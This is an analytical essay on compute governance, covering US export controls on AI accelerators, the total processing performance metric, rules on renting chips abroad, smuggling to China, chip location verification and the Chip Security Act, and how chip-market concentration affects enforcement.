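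Hardware is excludable because whoever has a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A government can therefore order a cloud provider to drop a customer, or order a chip designer not to supply them. It can't cut off access to published ideas this way. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

Officials can also count chips and look up their speed to estimate how large a model a cluster could train. A rule can then apply only above a numerical threshold, which exempts small users.

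Finally, a government that wants to enforce a rule needs to deal with only a few suppliers. TSMC makes the processors for nearly all leading accelerators, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPU design at over 90 percent.

Policies based on these properties don't all need the same kind of concentration:

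| Policy | Who has to cooperate | Does a dominant chip vendor help? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding large training sites | Power companies and planning authorities | No |
| Reporting large training runs | Clouds and developers | No |
| Cutting off a customer | The cloud that rents to it | No |
| Refusing chips to a country | Chip designers, or the factories they share | A little |
| Keeping a register of all chips | Chip designers and owners | Yes |
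| Checking a chip's location electronically | The designer of each kind of chip | Yes |

Most of these policies would work about as well if Nvidia had 30 percent of the market instead of 65, as long as TSMC still made the chips and a few companies still owned the largest clusters. Nvidia's dominance matters most when a government wants a change to the chip or its software, because the government could reach most of the world's accelerators by persuading or compelling Nvidia alone.

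Hardware controls work better for training than for inference. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips, but Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single copy of a finished model may need only a few dozen. Once the model's weights have spread, a government can't find every copy by looking for large data centres. Sastry and colleagues therefore argue for regulating development as well as use, but hardware controls still come too late for any dangerous model that someone has already released.

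### How the United States defines a controlled chip

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Its rules don't name Nvidia's products. They measure each chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = *peak operations per second, in trillions* × *number of bits in each operation*

The H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs an export licence. Some slower chips with high performance for their size also need one, because a buyer could otherwise get the same computing power from many small chips.

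Regulators had to learn which specifications matter. The first rule covered a fast chip only if it also had fast links to other chips. Nvidia could therefore sell Chinese customers the H800, which had the H100's arithmetic speed but slower links. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* criticises that rule for relying too much on link speed and for underestimating how much a developer could do with many weaker chips. The Commerce Department dropped the link test in 2023.

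TPP also leaves out memory. Nvidia's H20 fell under the limit because of its low arithmetic speed, even though its fast memory makes it good at inference. As developers do more reinforcement learning and inference, arithmetic speed alone becomes a less useful guide to what a chip can do. In 2025 the US government closed the gap for the H20 by requiring a licence for it as well.

US law reaches chips made in Taiwan because it covers some foreign products that depend on American technology. It also requires the companies that make and package advanced processors to presume that the chips are controlled if the designer doesn't have US approval. Since November 2026 they have had fewer ways to overcome that presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This kind of control depends on having few factories and would work just as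 well with twenty chip designers.

### Chip sales to China

The Commerce Department loosened its policy on direct sales to China in 2026. Until then, it refused licences for controlled chips by default. On 15 January it began to consider applications for certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

Applicants must certify that US customers have enough supply, and an independent laboratory must test each shipment before it leaves the United States. The rule published in the Federal Register also requires the Chinese buyer to screen its own customers, and the applicant to name remote users headquartered in China and seven other places. According to *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the exported chips' total TPP also can't exceed half that of the chips shipped for use in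 the United States. If US customers had received the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, the equivalent of up to 50,000 could go to China.

These conditions show how much officials can do just by counting chips and adding up their speeds. Checking who uses the chips after they arrive is harder. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that the H200 policy is hard to enforce and gives China high-end chips it wouldn't otherwise have, which could help it build better frontier models.

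Chinese companies can't avoid the licence requirement by buying through a foreign subsidiary. The Commerce Department confirmed in May 2026 guidance, described by Hogan Lovells, that the requirement applies to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent, wherever they take delivery. But a Chinese company could still rent someone else's chips.

### Renting chips abroad

The Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), addressed renting with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

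The rule applies to chips rather than cloud services. An exporter needs a licence if it knows a data centre will use the chips to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres that work together as one system count as one. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips have arrived. Cloud providers that were already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

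Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s, or a little over four of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks. With that many H100s, it would take more than three years to repeat the 54 days of Llama 3 training that Meta reported. But DeepSeek's V3 needed only about 2.8 million GPU-hours, which 760 H100s could supply in five months. The threshold would badly slow a company that trains the largest models, but it might not stop one that trains efficiently.

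The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because someone might send them on to China. Transactions with companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter reports them. An American cloud can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian cloud can.

The best evidence of the rule's effect on Chinese developers is a forecast reported in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Unnamed people familiar with the matter said that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. The forecast was made a week after the rule took effect, and Moonshot might still get a licence, keep some capacity below the threshold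 or find chips in China.

Another developer, Z.AI, was already late with a model of roughly 3 trillion weights. The same report attributes part of that delay to American companies' efforts to stop distillation (training one model on another's answers). The new rule could delay the model further, into 2027. It will be hard to tell how much of any slowdown in China comes from hardware controls, because both measures took effect at around the same time.

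The rule has affected cloud companies sooner. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the research firm's work, gives an estimate of $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared. Some of that capacity will probably go to customers elsewhere, because chips are still scarce.

### Checking where chips are

Export licences depend on chips staying where the buyer said they would be. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

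The senators were particularly interested in Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore, and questioned Huang about sales to the company and his undisclosed relationship with one of its former executives (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). US prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed was involved in smuggling Nvidia products to China. The company denies involvement.

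The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require exported chips to have some way to reveal illegal diversion. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, written statements from companies and electronic location checks.

An electronic check can estimate a chip's location by timing a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back a reply that only it could have produced. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending the message, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. A late reply is less informative, because the chip may have moved or the network may be slow. The check doesn't identify who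 is using the chip.

Nvidia belongs to the Semiconductor Industry Association, which opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. But in December 2025 Nvidia had announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their GPUs across data centres and could indicate which country the GPUs are in. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) reports that Nvidia will now make GPU tracking mandatory for some foreign customers. That makes it hard to argue that tracking is impossible, though it is harder when customers try to evade it.

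Nvidia has a stronger objection to remote off-switches, which it has said would give hackers and hostile governments a way to disable chips. The Chip Security Act would require location checks, which don't need an off-switch. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require an advanced GPU to have a valid licence before it could connect, and Nvidia's objection would apply much more strongly to that bill.

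The bill has also been criticized as too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee passed in March gives the government a year to introduce any requirement and allows "periodic" inspections, which needn't be random. Inspections that the owner can predict are much less useful than surprise ones. Rehman has no legal training, but both of Rehman's points follow from the wording of the bill.

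On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that the House's final version contains the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills, and that as of 9 December Congress was on track to pass them within days. The other two are the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment such as ASML's.

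### Giving US buyers priority

The Gain AI Act would have made chip designers offer their products to US buyers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it with the White House's support. The company argued that it never deprived American customers in order to serve others, so the bill would solve a problem that didn't exist. Congress left the act out of the defence bill in 2025 and has so far not adopted such a rule.

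That was easier to believe in 2025 than during the shortage of early 2026. Every H200 that goes to China also uses memory that could have gone into a chip for someone else. But giving priority to US buyers would mostly help those with the largest orders, and a small American startup could still have to wait behind them.

The January 2026 licensing rule keeps part of the idea by requiring a certificate of sufficient US supply and limiting volume. These conditions apply only to the chips the rule covers, and the government can change them without new legislation.

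### Making clouds identify their customers

A cloud provider knows more about how its chips are used than the chips' designer does. It has each customer's name and contract, and it can see how many chips the customer has linked together. Reports from cloud providers would therefore help a government find large training runs without any change to the hardware.

No US rule yet requires every cloud to identify and report its large customers. The November rule has a similar effect for clouds outside the United States, which need to know where a customer's ultimate parent company is based to keep buying American chips. The January rule requires Chinese companies that buy H200s to carry out checks.

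The Remote Access Security Act would go further by extending export law to remote use. The House passed it on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, but it isn't one of the three chip bills in the December defence package. Wise (2026), a trade lawyer, expects it to lead to more customer checks and record-keeping by cloud and data-centre operators.

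These checks would fall mainly on clouds rather than on Nvidia. A supplier can also impose customer checks by contract. Under Nvidia's disputed financing terms of July 2026, some clouds could rent only to customers Nvidia approved. A public rule may be preferable, since Nvidia could favour customers for commercial reasons and didn't have to explain its decisions.

Small neoclouds may find the checks difficult, since some of them already struggle with security. A requirement that applied only to very large jobs would affect fewer of them and not intrude on most customers' privacy. Sastry and colleagues recommend limiting controls to industrial-scale computing for this reason.

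### What TPUs and Trainium change

US export rules already cover Google's and Amazon's chips, because total processing performance (TPP) can be calculated for any accelerator. The TPU v7 scores about 36,000 and Trainium2 a little over 10,000, both well above the limit of 4,800. The measure is fairer to some designs than to others, but it applies regardless of brand.

Measures that work through one vendor's software, however, are harder to apply across several kinds of chip. Fleet Intelligence monitors Nvidia's GPUs. If the government wanted the same information about TPUs, Trainium and AMD's GPUs, each designer would have to build its own system, and officials would have to check that all of them worked. With only four designers, that would still be manageable.

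Chips that stay in their designer's own data centres need less tracking. Google doesn't have to trace a TPU through distributors and resellers if it installed the chip itself, and Amazon put hundreds of thousands of Trainium2 chips on a single campus. A regulator with the power to demand records could get an accurate count from each company.

Outsiders without that power know less about these chips than about Nvidia's. Epoch AI's early counts of TPUs and Trainium2 chips were much less accurate than its estimates for Nvidia. Companies that sell chips have to report revenue, but a company that makes chips for its own use can disclose very little unless the law requires more.

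In-house chips also expose a gap in the November rule, which applies only when someone exports chips or transfers them abroad. The rule doesn't seem to apply when a foreign company uses the internet to rent a TPU that Google has installed in the United States. The Institute for Security and Technology describes the Remote Access Security Act as an attempt to bring some remote use of US-based computers under export law.

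Google designs and owns its TPUs, offers them through its own cloud, and develops the models that DeepMind trains on them. When OpenAI rents GPUs from Oracle, a government can compare the two companies' reports, but every record of a Gemini training run on TPUs comes from Google.

TPUs may not stay easy to count, because Google has begun selling them to other companies. As they spread to new owners, tracking them will become more like tracking GPUs.

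### Knowing where frontier training takes place

Proposals to slow AI development made these questions more urgent in 2026. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support tools that would let countries slow automated AI development. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the government be able to block risky training, and that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Two years earlier, Sastry and colleagues had listed changing the overall pace of AI progress as a possible use of compute governance.

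A government has to know about a training run before it can block it. Concentrated supply makes the possible sites fairly easy to find, since only a few companies have enough linked accelerators for a frontier run. In the United States, officials could start with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, along with the cloud providers that serve them.

A government would then need to know what the chips are doing, and the versatility of GPUs makes this harder. The same cluster can train a model one month and serve customers the next, using a lot of power for both. A developer could stop a training run without an observer outside the building noticing any change. The government would need reports from the developer and the cloud, on-site inspectors, or what Sastry and colleagues call privacy-preserving workload monitoring, which would confirm what kind of job is running without revealing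 the customer's data. This kind of monitoring still needs research.

Separate chips for training and inference, such as Google's TPU 8t and 8i, would make it easier to tell the two uses apart. But reinforcement learning uses inference to produce the answers a model learns from, so a group of inference chips may also be part of a training run.

Amodei's waiting period would be harder to check through hardware. A developer that breaks the rule would be using a finished model to write code and suggest experiments, and this inference could take up a small part of a fleet that is already busy serving customers. Evaluators inside the company, whom Amodei also proposes, would be more likely to notice. Hardware records are most useful for the other part of the plan, because a new model still needs a large training run that takes weeks.

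Training may also spread across many data centres, which Sastry and colleagues noted in 2024 would make large runs harder to detect. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo moves in this direction by letting loosely connected groups of chips train one model. Each group could still be large enough to find, but an inspector who found one might not realise it was part of a larger run. The November rule's treatment of linked data centres is an early attempt to address this problem.

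An international agreement would need similar information from China. The United States would have to open its own data centres to some form of checking in return, and current relations make that difficult. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Beijing condemned the chip measures in the US defence bill. Controls designed to keep chips out of China also give Chinese companies a reason to hide the ones they have.

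### Have the controls limited China's computing power?

Legal sales to China fell sharply. The chip versions Nvidia made for China fell from more than a fifth of its AI chip sales in 2023 to almost nothing in 2025. Their share fell partly because sales grew elsewhere, and probably also because China discouraged Nvidia purchases.

Smuggling made up for some of the loss. AIAIAI.FYI cites SemiAnalysis data showing that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, compared with OpenAI's total capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If the chips in China provided as much computing per gigawatt as OpenAI's, they would amount to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than ten times what Huawei shipped in the last quarter of 2025.

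These figures allow a rough estimate of China's computing power. If Huawei's output rose steadily from its early 2024 rate to its late 2025 rate, the company shipped a little under 600,000 H100-equivalents in those two years. Adding the smuggled chips brings the total to about 2 million, slightly more than OpenAI used at the end of 2025. The true total is higher, because the estimate leaves out Nvidia chips that Chinese companies bought legally, Huawei's output in 2026 and everything that Chinese companies rent abroad.

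Both supporters and critics of the controls can cite these numbers. A country with dozens of AI developers and very large internet companies may have had only a few times the computing power of one American startup, which suggests the controls made a real difference. But enough restricted chips got through to train many frontier models, so the controls have made the chips more expensive and slower to get rather than kept them out.

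### Substitutes and better algorithms

Huang has long argued for looser controls, partly because he believes the controls push Chinese customers towards Huawei. According to CSIS, US controls were meant to hold Chinese factories at 14 to 16 nanometres. In September 2023, however, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, which is evidence that China can work around a technical limit. Huawei's AI chip output has also grown quickly.

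It is harder to show that the controls caused this. China was trying to build its own chip industry well before 2022, and all the leading accelerator designers expanded quickly in those years. Huawei still shipped only about 3 percent of the world's new AI computing capacity in late 2025. So far, controls on chipmaking equipment and memory have held back the substitutes more than controls on chips have encouraged them. That could change if Chinese companies learn to mass-produce their own high-bandwidth memory.

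Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit on computing power. According to The Business Times, Z.AI says its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion weights, performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion. If a new method halves the computing needed for a given result, a limit of 760 H100s allows as much capability as a limit of 1,520 did before. The government can lower the limit, but a lower limit affects more ordinary customers. Sastry and colleagues also accept that some dangerous specialised models need little computing power to begin with.

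However, efficiency also helps developers with large fleets. If American companies use the same methods on ten times as many chips, the controls may preserve their lead even as Chinese models improve. That would help a government that wants to stay ahead, but not one that wants to keep a particular dangerous ability out of everyone's reach.

### Who holds the chokepoint

A few suppliers and one government now have great influence over who can develop AI. Sastry and colleagues list concentration of power among the main risks of compute governance, along with threats to privacy and leaks of commercial secrets. They propose legal safeguards and regular reviews of what the controls cover.

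A mid-sized country that buys a cluster of US chips has no vote on how Washington uses this influence. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted all countries into tiers for access to chips. The Trump administration announced that May that it wouldn't enforce the rule. It formally withdrew most of the rule only in November 2026, in the same document that added licence requirements for five more countries. If US chips also needed a licence to switch on, as in Foster's plan, foreign buyers would have another reason to look for chips that Washington can't control.

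More chip designers would do little about this problem, because Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon are all American companies subject to the same export law.

Governments also come to depend on information from the companies they regulate. When Congress wanted to know whether chip tracking was possible, Nvidia was best placed to answer, but it also had the most to lose. Its trade association publicly doubted that tracking was possible, although by Foster's account Nvidia's own engineers and staff had no doubts. The November rule similarly depends on what exporters know about their customers, and much of that information is in the exporters' own files.

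Nvidia's influence has limits, though. Its lobbying got the Gain AI Act removed from the defence bill in 2025, but a year later three chip bills were moving through Congress, after both parties had turned against its chief executive. Stronger rivals could also help regulators. If Google or AMD offered a working location check, officials would no longer have to rely on Nvidia's claims about what a chip can do.
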